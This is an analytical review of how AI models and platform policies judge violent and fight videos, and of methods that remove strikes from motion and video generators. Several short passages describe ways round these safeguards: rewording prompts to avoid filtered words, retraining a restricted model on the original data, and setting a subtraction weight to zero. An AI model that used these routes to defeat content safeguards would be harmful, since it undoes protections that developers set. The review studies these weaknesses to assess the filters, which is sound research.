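*HarmVideoBench* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a model may need to understand. The first is visible or audible evidence, such as an assault on screen. The second is the meaning of the clip, which may depend on mocking narration or editing. The third is outside knowledge, for instance that a gesture is an insult in a particular community, or that viewers might copy a staged act and hurt themselves.

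Each of 1,379 harmful videos has one multiple-choice question of each kind, and 330 of the videos mainly concern violence or abuse. The models received 12 frames and a transcript. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers and the commercial models' release dates. Guessing would score about 25%.

| | Visible or audible evidence | Meaning of the clip | Knowledge from outside |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
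| People | 98.9 | 97.5 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 96.0 | 84.6 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 95.4 | 83.4 | 63.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 94.7 | 82.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 73.3 | 63.7 | 48.1 |

The leading models almost matched people on what was visible or audible, but scored about 30 percentage points lower when the task required outside knowledge. The people were trained annotators who knew the benchmark's rules, so ordinary viewers might have scored lower. All the videos are harmful, so the test can't measure whether a model would wrongly flag a boxing lesson.

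Wu and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-VL-8B to recognise when a question needed outside knowledge and look up relevant notes. It scored 70.1 per cent on those questions, compared with 66.8 per cent when they removed the notes. The notes came from annotations of the benchmark's training videos, so they probably suited the questions better than ordinary web search results would.

A model can learn outside knowledge of this kind, such as what a gesture means in a community, because many people know it and have written about it. Whether two strangers in a car park agreed to spar is a fact about one fight, which the model can't learn in the same way. Better training may therefore raise the scores in the last column without helping the model determine consent.

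Even when a model does use context, researchers may count its answer as a mistake. *Leveraging Vision Language Models for Understanding and Detecting Violence in Videos*, a 2025 conference paper by Avellaneda Gonzalez, Matsukawa and Suzuki, gives several examples from older models. In one, Video-LLaMA described police officers subduing and arresting someone in a hallway and concluded that the video was not violent. The researchers call this bias because they define violence as an act that causes or attempts to cause pain, injury or damage. If the label meant an unlawful attack, the answer could be right, depending on why and how the officers used force.

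BLIP-2 identified a fight between two girls in another picture but classified it as non-violent "because they are girls", which is harder to defend. Both models' answers depended on who was involved. A police officer's legal powers can be relevant to whether force is justified, but a fighter's sex doesn't make the fight harmless. A test that only counted how often context changed a model's answer would score both answers as successes.

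### Newer models and edited accidents

Most models in the tests of fighting and setting are small or no longer the latest. In *Same Clip, Different Moment*, Vasileva (2026) tested six newer models in November 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The clips show road and everyday accidents rather than fights. Models and human raters watched the same five-second, 31-frame segments and decided whether to issue a warning and how high the risk was.

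Vasileva compared risk ratings from one second before a hazard began with those from half a second after it began. People's ratings distinguished the two moments with an AUC of 73 per cent. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored about 6 percentage points lower, matching the weakest of the three raters. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14 points lower than people, and the weakest models scored 18 points lower.

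The models also made opposite kinds of error. One second before the hazard, Claude Opus 5.5 warned on 57 per cent of clips, compared with 25 per cent for people, so it would tire a user with false alarms. Half a second before the accident, Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL warned on only 19 per cent of clips, compared with 84 per cent for people, so it would often fail to warn the user in time.

To find out what the models were reacting to, Vasileva edited 207 of the accident videos. One version erased the other road user involved, and another only changed that road user's colour. Both versions went through the same editing software, so traces of editing should not explain a difference between them. Half a second before the accident, erasing the road user reduced warnings by 16 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. So the models were responding at least partly to the hazard, not just to a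 busy road. But some of them still warned after a clean removal, when people could see no reason for a warning.

The same method could test whether a model takes account of a boxing ring. An editor could erase the ropes, gloves and referee from one copy of a boxing video and only recolour them in another, leaving every punch unchanged. If a model gave both copies the same label, it probably would not be using those cues. People would also have to judge the edited copies, because two men in matching shorts may still look like boxers without the ring.

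## What context do video platforms ask for before they allow a fight?

Video platforms mostly ask for context that a viewer can see or hear, such as a referee, a reporter's narration or credits for a stunt team. They seldom ask whether the fighters agreed to fight or who started it, probably because a moderator can't determine this from the upload alone. The decision is rarely just whether to allow or delete a fight, because a platform can also hide it from children, cover it with a warning, stop recommending it or refuse to run adverts beside it.

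### How YouTube decides

YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies* ban violent footage that someone posts to shock or disgust viewers, and the examples include street fights, physical attacks and robberies. A moderator who applies them to a fight has to answer roughly these questions:

1. Is this footage that YouTube may refuse whatever the context? Violent sexual assault belongs here, and so does video that an attacker films during a deadly or major violent event.
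2. Are the fighters minors? If so, the video breaks the rules unless they are only play fighting and viewers can tell.
3. If they are adults, is this a professional or professionally supervised sporting event? If so, the fight itself is no violation.
4. Is the violence staged? If so, viewers need enough context to know that, or YouTube treats the video like the real thing.
5. If the video does break a rule, does it have enough educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context to stay up anyway?

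YouTube sets no order for the first four, but YouTube does explain that reviewers look for a violation before they consider an exception.

The third question uses supervision as a stand-in for consent. In *Jobidon*, the Canadian judges asked whether two men had agreed to fight and how badly they meant to hurt each other. YouTube's reviewers look for an organised event, which usually but not always leads to the same answer. For example, two adult friends who spar in gloves in a garage have both consented, but nobody is supervising them, so a reviewer could reasonably call it a brawl.

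The rules don't make clear how much the uploader's purpose matters. The general ban on street fights covers footage posted with "the intent to shock or disgust viewers", but the list of forbidden examples includes beatings and brawls outside supervised sport and doesn't mention intent. Someone who posts a brawl without comment therefore uploads a forbidden example but perhaps doesn't break the general ban. Reviewers treat the title, description and tags as evidence of intent. They also consider how long the violence lasts, whether it is the focus of the video and whether the uploader has blurred it.

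YouTube requires a fight between minors to be play and to look like play. Even teachers watching in the playground often have trouble telling play fights from real ones. Under this rule, YouTube can remove a rough but friendly game as well as a real fight. A video is more likely to stay up if it includes the laughter afterwards than if it ends at the last blow.

This YouTube policy doesn't mention self-defence. A video of a shopkeeper fighting off a robber raises the same questions as a video of the robbery, and YouTube bans footage of violent robberies if it offers viewers no education or explanation.

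### Where the explanation has to appear

YouTube's exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic videos depends on both what the context is and where it appears. For graphic violence, the context must be in the picture or the sound. A title or description is not enough, because the description may not appear when another website embeds the video. Tags and comments, including pinned comments, don't count for any kind of video.

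Video platforms ask for fairly specific context. Security footage of a robbery is more likely to stay up if the video explains when and where the crime took place and why someone has posted it, and less likely to if it has a laughing emoji on top. For dangerous behaviour, saying "Don't try this at home" may not be enough unless the speaker also explains the possible harm.

YouTube is more lenient with staged violence. It accepts the title or description as a sign that a scene is fictional, so writing "rehearsal for a stage fight" in the description may keep a staged brawl online, while an accurate description of a real brawl would not. YouTube also has a looser rule for graphic footage of war zones, civil unrest and disasters, where the description can again supply the context. A fight during a riot might therefore need less explanation inside the video than a fight outside a pub. I doubt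 that anyone planned this difference, but moderators have to apply it.

A video is removed if it breaks a rule and no exception applies. A first violation usually brings a warning, and three strikes within 90 days can get the channel shut down. Age restriction hides a video from under-18s and anyone not signed in. It is for material that has enough context but is not suitable for all ages, such as news coverage showing people injured in a crash. A supervised boxing match or an ordinary film fight normally needs no action.

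### Adverts, falls and short fights

A video that is good enough to stay up may still earn nothing. YouTube's *Advertiser-friendly content guidelines* are more detailed about fights and falls than the rules on removal:

| What the video shows | Advertising income |
|---|---|
| A tumble down a hill or into a wall as part of a script or sport | Full |
| Boxing in a fitness centre or arena | Full |
| Self-defence moves taught in a tutorial | Full |
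| Minors play fighting, with no injury or distress | Full |
| A street fight with visible injury, in an educational context | Limited |
| A long street fight with no educational context, even without injury | None |
| A video focused on violence between minors | None |

The rule on tumbles covers falls that happen "accidentally or purposely" in a script or sport. It treats a stunt performer and a footballer who trips the same way, which avoids the problem in CueBench, where falling down is an anomaly in every scene. It is less clear whether the rule covers somebody who trips at home, outside any script or sport. Severity still matters, so a video that directly shows a person dying in a fall from a bridge earns no money outside educational, documentary or news contexts.

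Duration affects how much ad income a video can earn. When no injury is visible, a "fleeting" fight can earn full income, while a "focal or prolonged" street fight earns none unless it is educational. An editor could move the same fight from one category to the other by trimming it, so a label for advertisers would need to record how much of the video the fight occupies.

### What changed in 2025

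YouTube tightened its rules for drama first. On 1 May 2025, it began hiding scripted scenes with human actors from viewers under 18 if the scenes focus on torture or on a violent death that shows blood.

From 17 November, YouTube applied age restrictions to game footage with "realistic human characters" that focuses on torture or on mass violence against non-combatants, Social Media Today reports. Older uploads could be restricted but would not bring a strike against the channel. Games were previously exempt from the rules on dramatised violence, according to Outlook Respawn's *YouTube Tightens Age Restrictions on Violent Gaming Videos*. A YouTube spokesperson said that a restriction might apply to a scene that is "non-fleeting or zoomed in", and creators can avoid the restriction by blurring the scene. A fist fight between two game characters is too minor for this rule, but the rule is relevant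 to generated video because it depends on how human a character looks.

In December, YouTube added public-interest material, such as parliamentary proceedings and campaign speeches, to the exceptions in its policies on nudity, hate speech, dangerous acts and several other subjects (Naidu, 2025, *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*). The violence policy now has similar wording. Few fight videos will benefit, though footage of a fight during a parliamentary session might.

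### Meta, TikTok and Twitch

Meta first considers injury. Its *Violent and Graphic Content* policy has no category for fights, so a video of two men trading punches without blood or serious danger falls outside it, though other Meta policies may still apply. Meta limits videos with visible blood to adults. It adds a warning screen to videos of a violent death, a life-threatening event such as a fall from a great height, or violence against someone who is being forcibly restrained. A blow to someone pinned on the ground during a grapple can therefore get a warning screen when the same blow in a standing fight would not.

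Meta removes imagery that would otherwise get a warning screen if the caption shows that the person posting it takes pleasure in the suffering. It makes an exception for acts of self-defence, such as someone fighting off an armed robber. To apply this exception, a reviewer has to know who attacked whom, which the models that Baker and colleagues tested often got wrong.

TikTok puts more weight on who is fighting. Its September 2025 guidelines, reproduced in full in TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), allowed professionals to show combat sports and stunts, with a warning label. Real fights that might injure someone could stay up, but only for adults and outside the For You feed, where TikTok recommends videos. TikTok was due to replace these guidelines on 24 September 2026, according to toolongdidntread's *Community Guidelines* (2026), a page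 that tracks such changes.

TikTok applied a second test to amateurs. It removed dangerous activities by non-professionals if they involved visible or imminent "significant" harm, including concussion and broken bones, and restricted those likely to cause only bruises or small cuts. Moderators could therefore limit an amateur knockout to adults if they classed it as a fight, or remove it if they classed it as a dangerous game.

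The 2025 rules also kept the build-up to a serious injury out of the For You feed, even when the video stopped before anyone got hurt. This restriction might have covered the British street clips that researchers showed to camera operators. The sections on graphic content and youth abuse did not make an exception for play fighting, as YouTube did, but they allowed documentaries about the abuse of young people if they did not show the abuse.

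Live video leaves no time to add narration before viewers see it. Twitch's *Community Guidelines* are the strictest of the four, with indefinite suspension for showing or promoting attempts to physically harm others. The section on violence mentions no exception for sport, although the ban, read literally, would include boxing. Twitch treats streamers differently if they lose control of a broadcast because someone attacks them, and takes the channel down temporarily.

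Twitch also makes no exception for a stunt or gag that "could reasonably be expected to cause physical injury". A trained performer's drop onto a mat would probably be allowed, but the same drop onto concrete would not, so a moderator has to consider the landing surface.

Of these policies, Twitch's rule on verbal harassment comes closest to a check for consent. When an exchange of insults is hard to interpret on its own, Twitch may wait for the target to indicate that it was not friendly banter. Twitch has no equivalent provision for punches.

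### Three clips under four sets of rules

Suppose a phone video shows one man knocking another down on a pavement. The man on the ground has bruises but no visible blood, and his life is not in danger. One user uploads it as "Watch this guy get beat-up!", a title that YouTube itself gives as an example of what it bans. A broadcaster then uses the footage in a report whose narrator explains what happened. The third clip looks the same, but two stunt performers made it and nothing in the video, title or description reveals that. The likely results are:

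| | YouTube | Meta | TikTok, 2025 rules | Twitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment title | Removal | No action under the graphic-content policy | Adults only, or removal if the title praises the violence | Suspension |
| News report | Stays up, perhaps for adults only | No action | Adults only | Unclear |
| Unmarked stunt | Removal | No action | Adults only | Suspension |

Only YouTube clearly treats the two clips differently. Meta's policy doesn't cover either clip, because the fall wasn't serious enough. If the man had hit his head and nearly died, Meta would put a warning on the news report, and it would remove the first clip if its title counted as enjoying his suffering. TikTok applies the same restriction to ordinary fights and graphic public-interest footage, so the narrator may make no difference.

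If the stunt performers appeal and send in their contracts and a photograph of the mat, this evidence would support moving the clip to the category for professional stunts under TikTok's 2025 rules. It may not help on YouTube, because the complaint was that viewers could not tell the stunt was staged, and the evidence doesn't change what they see in the clip. The performers would do better to upload it again with a credit at the start.

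### A regulator and a film classifier

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, has to decide what counts as harmful to children under the Online Safety Act. Its *Guidance on content harmful to children* has separate sections on violent content and dangerous stunts, and a presentation by Lazarus (2026) summarises the first. The violent category includes material that encourages serious violence against a person or gives instructions for it, and depictions of "real or realistic serious violence". According to the summary, the category excludes professional or licensed sport and content that depicts violence without actively encouraging it. The second exclusion presumably applies only to the rule on encouragement, since otherwise it would contradict the rule on depictions. Journalism and violence in games need to be judged with further context.

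All 247 children Ofcom spoke to for a research project had seen violent content online, The Courier reports. For many, sharing videos of local school and street fights had become normal. Some did it for status, and others so that their friends wouldn't think they were different. A test of whether the sharer meant to shock anyone would miss the children who were trying to fit in.

The exemption for sport does not apply when the concern is imitation. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) sets age ratings for films. *A guide to violence*, published by the BBFC, says its examiners consider how detailed and frequent the violence is, whether it is realistic, comic or fantastical, and its context. It also says that content made up of sporting violence, such as wrestling, is unlikely to get a U or PG, the two lowest ratings, because audiences worry that young children will copy it.

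A refereed match between trained, consenting wrestlers satisfies YouTube and Ofcom, but a young child may still try one of the throws on a sibling. YouTube's sports rule is mainly about the act, while the part of the BBFC's guide on imitation is about the effect on a viewer, so both judgments can be right. For television, Ofcom also considers imitation. Its Broadcasting Code bars programmes made mainly for children from showing violence that is dangerous and easy for them to copy, unless there is strong editorial justification.

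### When moderators get it wrong

The best-documented mistakes concern records of abuse. In one case summarised by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, Meta removed a graphic video that a user had posted to raise awareness. Meta then restored the video with a warning screen, hid it from under-18s on Instagram and left it out of recommendations to adults. It conceded that the post should have stayed up even if internal organs had been visible.

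Meta also added a copy of that video to a bank it uses to find identical videos. A bank like this can spread a correction or a mistake quickly. It matches the footage, so by itself it can't distinguish a post that condemns an attack from one that celebrates it.

In two cases about teachers hitting children, the useful context was outside the video. Meta's *Videos of teachers hitting children* describes a rule against showing non-sexual child abuse, "real or non-real", whatever the reason for sharing it. Meta nevertheless restored one of the two videos with a warning label, because it was newsworthy and the press had reported that a lawyer for the child's parents had shared it, which Meta took as the parents' consent to publication. Meta referred both cases to its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its decisions, because it found them difficult.

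Wrongly removed combat sport is much harder to count. TikTok (2025) reported that automated systems took down over 85 per cent of the content it removed for breaking its rules, and that 99 per cent of that content was removed before anyone reported it. These figures measure how quickly TikTok acted, not how many removals were mistakes. If a system removes 1,000 videos, 990 of them before anyone reports them, and 200 of the 1,000 are boxing matches that the rules allow, the early-removal rate is 99 per cent even though one removal in five is a mistake.

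TikTok added that appeal rates stayed steady as it relied more on automation. This is mildly reassuring, but a boxing club that doesn't understand the rule may never appeal, and a steady rate doesn't show how many appeals succeeded. The share of successful appeals, with combat sport counted separately, would be more informative. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives the prevalence of graphic violence, the amount of content Meta acts on and the share it finds before users report it, but none of these measures shows how often Meta removes combat sport by mistake.

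According to TikTok's report to California, its software automatically deletes a video only when it detects a violation with high confidence, and sends other suspected violations to human moderators. A detector trained mostly on street fights could mislabel a judo throw with high confidence, and the video would then be deleted without human review.

### When no fight took place

Platforms wrote most of these rules for footage of real people. Meta's *Policies* state that its standards also apply to AI-generated content, but some of the rules mean something different when no real person is fighting.

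A generated boxing match has no professional supervision, only a picture of a referee. Whether YouTube's sports exemption should cover it depends on the exemption's purpose. If the purpose is to avoid rewarding people who beat each other up, the generated match is harmless even without the referee. If it is to spare viewers the sight of a brawl, a generated referee works as well as a real one. I think the second purpose fits better with a policy that puts so much emphasis on what viewers can tell, though the text doesn't settle it.

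For generated video, the rule on staged violence matters most, because every generated fight is effectively staged. Under YouTube's policy, a convincing generated street fight needs some sign that it is fictional. The person who publishes it can add a title or an on-screen label, but the model's raw output may have neither, so a filter that runs during generation may have to decide without them. An explanation typed only into the prompt doesn't help viewers, because they never see it.

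Labeling a clip as AI-generated would cover part of this. TikTok's 2025 rules required such a label for realistic scenes and people, and allowed moderators to remove, restrict or label a video that lacked it. But viewers can learn from the label only whether the fight happened. The fight may still be unsuitable for a nine-year-old, and a teenager may still copy a choke from it.

YouTube's distinction between human actors and animation also works badly here. YouTube is more likely to restrict dramatised violence if it involves real actors, and a photorealistic generated man is neither an actor nor obviously a cartoon. Meta has a category that fits better, fictional imagery that closely resembles a photograph or video of a real person. Meta allows only adults to see a knife piercing the skin of a photorealistic fictional character, but does not list the same wound in a drawing. Moderators can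 also apply Ofcom's phrase "real or realistic" without finding out how the clip was made.

The news exception is much narrower for generated fights. A news narrator can explain what real footage of a fight shows, but the same narration over a generated fight makes a false report unless the narrator says it is a simulation. TikTok's 2025 rules banned generated content that misled viewers about a crisis such as a conflict, even if it was labeled. Narration that would make real footage acceptable on YouTube could therefore make generated footage less acceptable.

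Consent also matters when a generated video shows a real person. TikTok's 2025 rules forbade "victimizing depictions" and the use of a private person's likeness without permission, so a user who generated a video of a classmate getting punched would break them even though nobody touched the classmate. An agreement to spar wouldn't count as permission to use someone's likeness. Since February 2025, YouTube has also removed realistic simulations of dead people describing how they died.

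Appeals also work differently for generated clips. The lawyer who shared the video of a teacher hitting a child gave Meta a fact about a real event that a reviewer could check. A generated clip has no witness, police report or earlier footage. An uploader can show who made the clip and why, but nothing outside the clip can show who started the fight.

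## How do safety measures for generated movement treat strikes?

Most published safety measures for generated movement remove strikes regardless of their purpose. They turn a boxing drill and a beating into much the same thing, usually a wave, a vague gesture or a person standing still. The clearest exception is an October 2026 filter for robots, which lets a robot punch a wall unless a person is in view.

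The usual technique is unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of output. Developers divide the clips into a forget set, which the model should stop imitating, and a retain set, which it should imitate as well as before. The movements the model loses therefore depend on how developers sort the clips.

### From a word list to a set of tokens

In Human Motion Unlearning (AAAI 2026), De Matteis and colleagues sorted clips using a hand-made list of violent words. A clip went into the forget set if any of its descriptions contained a listed word. A clip of someone kicking a football therefore counts as violent if a description uses the word "kick".

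HumanML3D has about three descriptions per clip, so one person's choice of verb can put a clip in the forget set. If each of three people has a 10 per cent chance of calling an ambiguous leg movement a kick, the clip has a 27 per cent chance of being included (1 − 0.9³).

This list produced the shares given earlier for HumanML3D (7.7 per cent) and Motion-X (14.9 per cent). In HumanML3D, the most common violent actions were kicks (3.4 per cent of all clips) and punches (1.7 per cent). In Motion-X, which includes video from the web, weapons made up 5.0 per cent and kicks 4.9 per cent. Its violent share also includes kung fu and taekwondo.

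The next step relies on the fact that both models in the study, MoMask and BAMM, build a motion from a fixed stock of short pieces called tokens. A decoder then turns the sequence of tokens into a moving skeleton. Each token covers about four frames, or a fifth of a second in HumanML3D, so a punch takes several tokens.

De Matteis and colleagues give each token a score:

*score = forget clips that contain the token ÷ retain clips that contain it*

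Here is an invented dataset of 1,000 clips, with 77 in the forget set and 923 in the retain set:

| Token | Forget clips | Retain clips | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leg rises high to the side | 12 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Arm shoots forward | 40 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Weight moves to the front foot | 60 | 600 | 0.1 |

If the developer replaces the top two tokens, the method overwrites the leg and arm tokens, each with a randomly chosen safe token plus a little noise. The weight-shift token stays because it is about as common in harmless clips as in violent ones, even though it appears in more violent clips than either of the other two. When the model later selects the arm token, the decoder produces a piece of some other movement. The ten harmless clips that used the arm token, perhaps of people reaching for a shelf, also become harder to reproduce.

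The scores depend on the word list as much as on the movement. Suppose 30 of the 40 violent clips with the arm token show people training alone, and the developer decides that training is harmless. The token now appears in 10 forget clips and 40 retain clips, so its score falls from 4.0 to 0.25 and it is probably kept, although the movement in the clips hasn't changed.

Some tokens correspond to recognisable strikes. When De Matteis and colleagues inserted token 140 into motions generated from harmless descriptions, the figure kicked high with its left leg, and token 344 produced a lower kick with the right. Replacing the tokens takes about 15 seconds, whereas retraining a model without the violent clips takes about a day.

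The team also applied the method to throwing, jumping, crawling and squatting, with mixed success. The method can target any movement that its user can list words for, so the user alone decides that kicking is harmful and crawling is not.

### How well the replacement works

The main measure is the Fréchet distance, usually called FID, which compares the statistical features of generated motions with those of real ones. A low value means the two are similar. On the forget set, De Matteis and colleagues want the distance to be close to that of a model trained from scratch without violent clips.

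| Distance from real forget-set clips | Original model | After token replacement | Trained without violent clips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MoMask, HumanML3D | 1.16 | 15.66 | 16.36 |
| BAMM, HumanML3D | 0.96 | 7.47 | 12.67 |
| MoMask, Motion-X | 6.89 | 7.08 | 9.94 |

On HumanML3D, replacing tokens moved MoMask 95 per cent of the way to the retrained model and BAMM 56 per cent of the way. Ordinary movement got only slightly worse, with MoMask's distance on the retain set rising from 0.041 to 0.050.

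On Motion-X, the method moved MoMask only 6 per cent of the way. De Matteis and colleagues still report a success there, based on a second measure of how well the motion fits a description with the violent word hidden. Their method scored 9.36, the best of the unlearning methods (lower is better), but the original model, which could still generate kicks, scored 9.29. The method's good score probably reflects how little it changed the model. Motion-X, where the method failed, is the larger dataset and has nearly twice the share of violent clips.

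### SafeMo turns a punch into a wave

*SafeMo* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the word list with a language model that assigns each description one of three levels. Level 1 is safe, level 2 is partly harmful, and level 3 is harmful as a whole. The system then rewrites the harmful part of a level 2 description, or all of a level 3 description. Two motion generators produce new movements to match the rewritten text, and these movements replace the originals in the dataset.

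One original description, in which a person "makes a quick punch with their right arm", mentions no target, opponent or anger. The replacement describes "a friendly wave" instead, after which the man slowly raises the same hand to his face. In another description, someone throws a dart, which the safe version replaces with an arm stretch and an overhand motion. Although a dart can injure someone, most people who throw one are aiming at a board, and nothing in the description suggests otherwise.

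The second part of SafeMo changes the model itself, a text-to-motion system called DiP. Wang and colleagues first train a deliberately bad copy. It learns to reproduce the unsafe motions well, and the training also pushes it away from the original model's behaviour on safe ones. The difference between the copy and the original is meant to isolate the ability to produce harmful movement. They then subtract that difference from the original:

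*safe model = original − α × (bad copy − original)*

For example, if one of the model's internal numbers is 2.0 in the original and 2.3 in the bad copy, the difference is 0.3. The safe model uses 1.7 when α is 1 and 1.4 when α is 2. The method changes many such numbers at once, all in small added components that leave the original intact.

A version called SafeMo-Static uses α = 1 for every request. SafeMo-Gated first uses the language model to check each request, then applies α = 2 to unsafe ones and 0.05 to safe ones. The gate preserves ordinary movement well. In a test on descriptions that the model had not trained on, a matching program tried to pick the right description for each motion from 32 options. For safe motions, it succeeded 37.6 per cent of the time with the subtraction switched off, 31.7 per cent with SafeMo-Static and 37.8 per cent with SafeMo-Gated. For unsafe descriptions,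 the figures were 23.7, 19.6 and 8.7 per cent respectively.

The gate classifies the text of the request and does not check the resulting movement. The full subtraction therefore applies to a boxing lesson if the gate classifies the request as unsafe, and almost none of it applies to a kick described in words that the gate classifies as safe.

### Why a larger distance does not mean less harm

De Matteis and colleagues aim to match the distance of a model that never saw violent clips, whereas Wang and colleagues use the same measure but count any increase as an improvement. On HumanML3D's forget set, DiP trained without the violent clips had a distance of 3.0. SafeMo-Gated had a distance of 31.1, which is a strong result by Wang and colleagues' standard but would be far above the target set by De Matteis and colleagues.

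A simplified version of the measure shows the problem. If a motion had only one feature, such as the top speed of the hand, the distance between two groups would be

*(difference between their averages)² + (difference between their spreads)²*.

Say that the real punches average 5 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 1. Three models that have stopped imitating them might score as follows:

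| What the model produces instead | Average speed | Standard deviation | Distance from real punches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Friendly waves | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Much harder punches | 9 | 1 | 16 |
| A person standing still | 0 | 0 | 26 |

The harder punches score as well as the waves, and standing still scores better than both. The real measure uses many learned features, so an exact tie is unlikely, but it still shows only how much the output has changed, not whether it has become safer. The matching test would probably detect the harder punches, since they still fit the word "punch". However, it doesn't show whether the punch a model has lost belonged to an assault or to a fitness class.

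SafeMo's results fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues observed that the gated version tends to produce stationary or repetitive figures, sometimes with sliding feet, when given an unsafe description. They state that they aim to remove the unsafe meaning, not to supply a good substitute. When they left out one part of the training, the gated version's distance rose from 28.1 to 46.9 with almost no effect on safe motion. By their rule this was an improvement, but they kept that part because it made the results more stable across both versions.

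They also surveyed 50 people, and 98 per cent agreed that SafeMo-Gated had removed the unsafe components. This is useful evidence that the kicks were gone. But neither project showed that harm had fallen, because neither measured an outcome outside the model, such as how many injuries robots caused or how many people used the motions to threaten someone.

### The case for judging the movement alone

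There is still a good argument for labelling a strike by its movement alone. A motion file doesn't include the scene, so someone else can take a punch that an animator generated for a boxing drill and use it in a murder scene. Of the labels "punch" and "boxing drill", only "punch" would still be accurate.

The file can also drive a robot. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CSF*, used an existing text-to-motion generator to drive a physical Unitree G1. A developer who releases such a generator can't know whether a cartoon character or a 35-kilogram robot will perform the punches it generates.

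Asking users about their purpose does not help much if the model is open, meaning that anyone can download it and run it privately. A user can type "for a karate class", and nobody will check whether it is true. Users can also avoid suspicious words. De Matteis and colleagues give the example of a prompt about a man who "pulls his arm back and then swings it forward", which may produce the same motion as a request for a punch. Someone who has to make one decision for every future user and scene can base it on little except the movement.

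De Matteis and colleagues propose that developers release a restricted version to the public and keep a full version for professional use, so that animators can still generate violent movements. Developers would then need to check only the professional users, which is feasible because a company can require a film studio to identify itself and sign a contract.

However, the argument depends on the restriction being hard to get around. HumanML3D contains the punches and kicks, so anyone who has the dataset can copy them directly or use them to retrain the restricted model. Retraining may be quick. De Matteis and colleagues needed only about ten minutes to fine-tune MoMask for five rounds on safe clips, although they did not test how long it would take to teach it the violent ones again. SafeMo is even easier to undo if a developer releases the original model with the subtraction as a separate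 component, because a user can set α to zero.

The benefit of removing strikes also depends on what the movement is for. A robot can injure someone by punching them, so the case for removal is much stronger for a model that controls robots than for one that animates games, even if the two produce the same joint positions. A punch on a screen can't injure anyone, and a person who wants to hit someone doesn't need a 3D model of a punch.

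### What sport, dance and animation lose

The word list classes about 1,100 clips in HumanML3D as violent, although each shows a figure alone. Some performers may have been imagining an attack and others practising a sport, but the list doesn't distinguish between the two. De Matteis and colleagues' examples of successful removal include a request for a person who "practices a taekwondo high kick".

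SafeMo's published examples of unsafe requests include practising karate moves across the floor, practising kicks, and throwing something like a quarterback. Another is a person walking forward with exaggerated backward kicks at every step, which would suit a warm-up exercise or a comic dance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the language model is slightly oversensitive and placed some golf and dance descriptions in level 2, but they don't give its false positive rate.

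Making the removal harder to evade also blocks more harmless movement. To test whether users could get round their method, De Matteis and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite requests for kicks without naming the kick. One rewrite described a man who swings his right leg back and forth. Replacing the tokens suppressed this movement too, which the researchers count as a success. But a physiotherapist or football coach might type the same sentence to ask for a stretch. If both requests produce the same motion, a method that acts on the motion must block both or neither.

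The proposal for two versions would protect a film studio, but it's less clear who else would qualify. A student animator, a village judo club and a choreographer without a company have legitimate uses but may lack professional credentials. De Matteis and colleagues do not specify who would decide. In their ethical statement, they warn that others could use such methods to censor legitimate content or erase cultural practices, and that the same motion may be appropriate in martial arts training but harmful elsewhere. Yet the word list gives a traditional martial art the same label as a beating.

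### Erasing kicks from video

*Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes a method that targets 20 movements, including kicking, punching, choking, tackling and dragging, regardless of whether they are directed at a person or a door. A safety measure could in principle distinguish these cases, because a generated video shows what is being kicked.

Video models of this type start from random noise and refine it over many steps. At each step, the method runs the model once with the full request and once with the word "kicks" neutralised. The difference between the two outputs estimates what that word contributes. The method then subtracts five times that amount, mainly from the parts of the picture where the difference is largest.

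In one of Liu and Zhang's examples, a man who was kicking a door now stands calmly in front of it. In another, a child who was kicking autumn leaves now stands on the pavement, and the leaves are gone. Both examples demonstrate the technique well, but neither original scene showed violence against anyone.

The method also looks for the chosen word in the request and generates the video normally if it isn't there. It can therefore block a video of a child who "kicks" leaves and allow one of a man who "drives his boot into" somebody's ribs.

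Seventeen volunteers compared the results with those of an older method, VideoEraser. They thought the new method suppressed the action better in 57.9 per cent of comparisons, VideoEraser did so in 12.1 per cent, and the two were about equal in the rest. Suppression still varied widely between movements. On an automatic measure of how recognisable the action was, the score for punching fell by 3.81 points, while the score for choking rose by 0.40 on the same model.

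As a control, Liu and Zhang replaced the calculated correction with a random one of the same size. Over five movements, the random correction still lowered the automatic score by 1.19 points, 65 per cent of the 1.84-point drop from the calculated correction. Much of that drop may therefore come from disturbing the video at all, which is a reason to be cautious about treating the score as evidence of precise removal.

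*FOMO* (2026) describes another way to unlearn movements in video, which pairs each movement with a safe replacement. Fighting becomes a friendly conversation, for example, and dancing becomes standing. The other four test movements are running, walking, jumping and sticking out the tongue. Across all six, the average share of videos that showed the unwanted movement fell from 96.67 to 12.50 per cent. Like the experiments with crawling, these tests show that the technique works on movements in general, but not that removing a particular movement is a good idea.

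### Checking the video against written rules

Another approach is to check the finished video instead of changing the generator. *SAFEWATCH* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) introduces a guardrail, a separate model that checks content against a set of rules. The operator writes the rules in ordinary language and can change them without retraining the model. The guardrail reports whether the video breaks each rule, describes the video, and explains its decision.

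This design is much better suited to strikes than a list of forbidden movements. One company could forbid realistic assaults but allow refereed boxing, and another, with younger users, could forbid both. If the system flags a fight in a ring, its explanation may show whether it failed to detect the referee or misapplied the rule. Chen and colleagues trained and tested the system on a collection of 2 million real and generated videos in six categories of harm.

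How the operator divides the rules could affect the result. SafeWatch processes each rule without access to the text of the others, to save time and avoid favouring whichever rule comes first. If rule 3 forbids fights and rule 8 allows supervised sport, the system processes the ban without the exception. It may still combine the two when it writes its answer, but putting them in the same rule would be safer.

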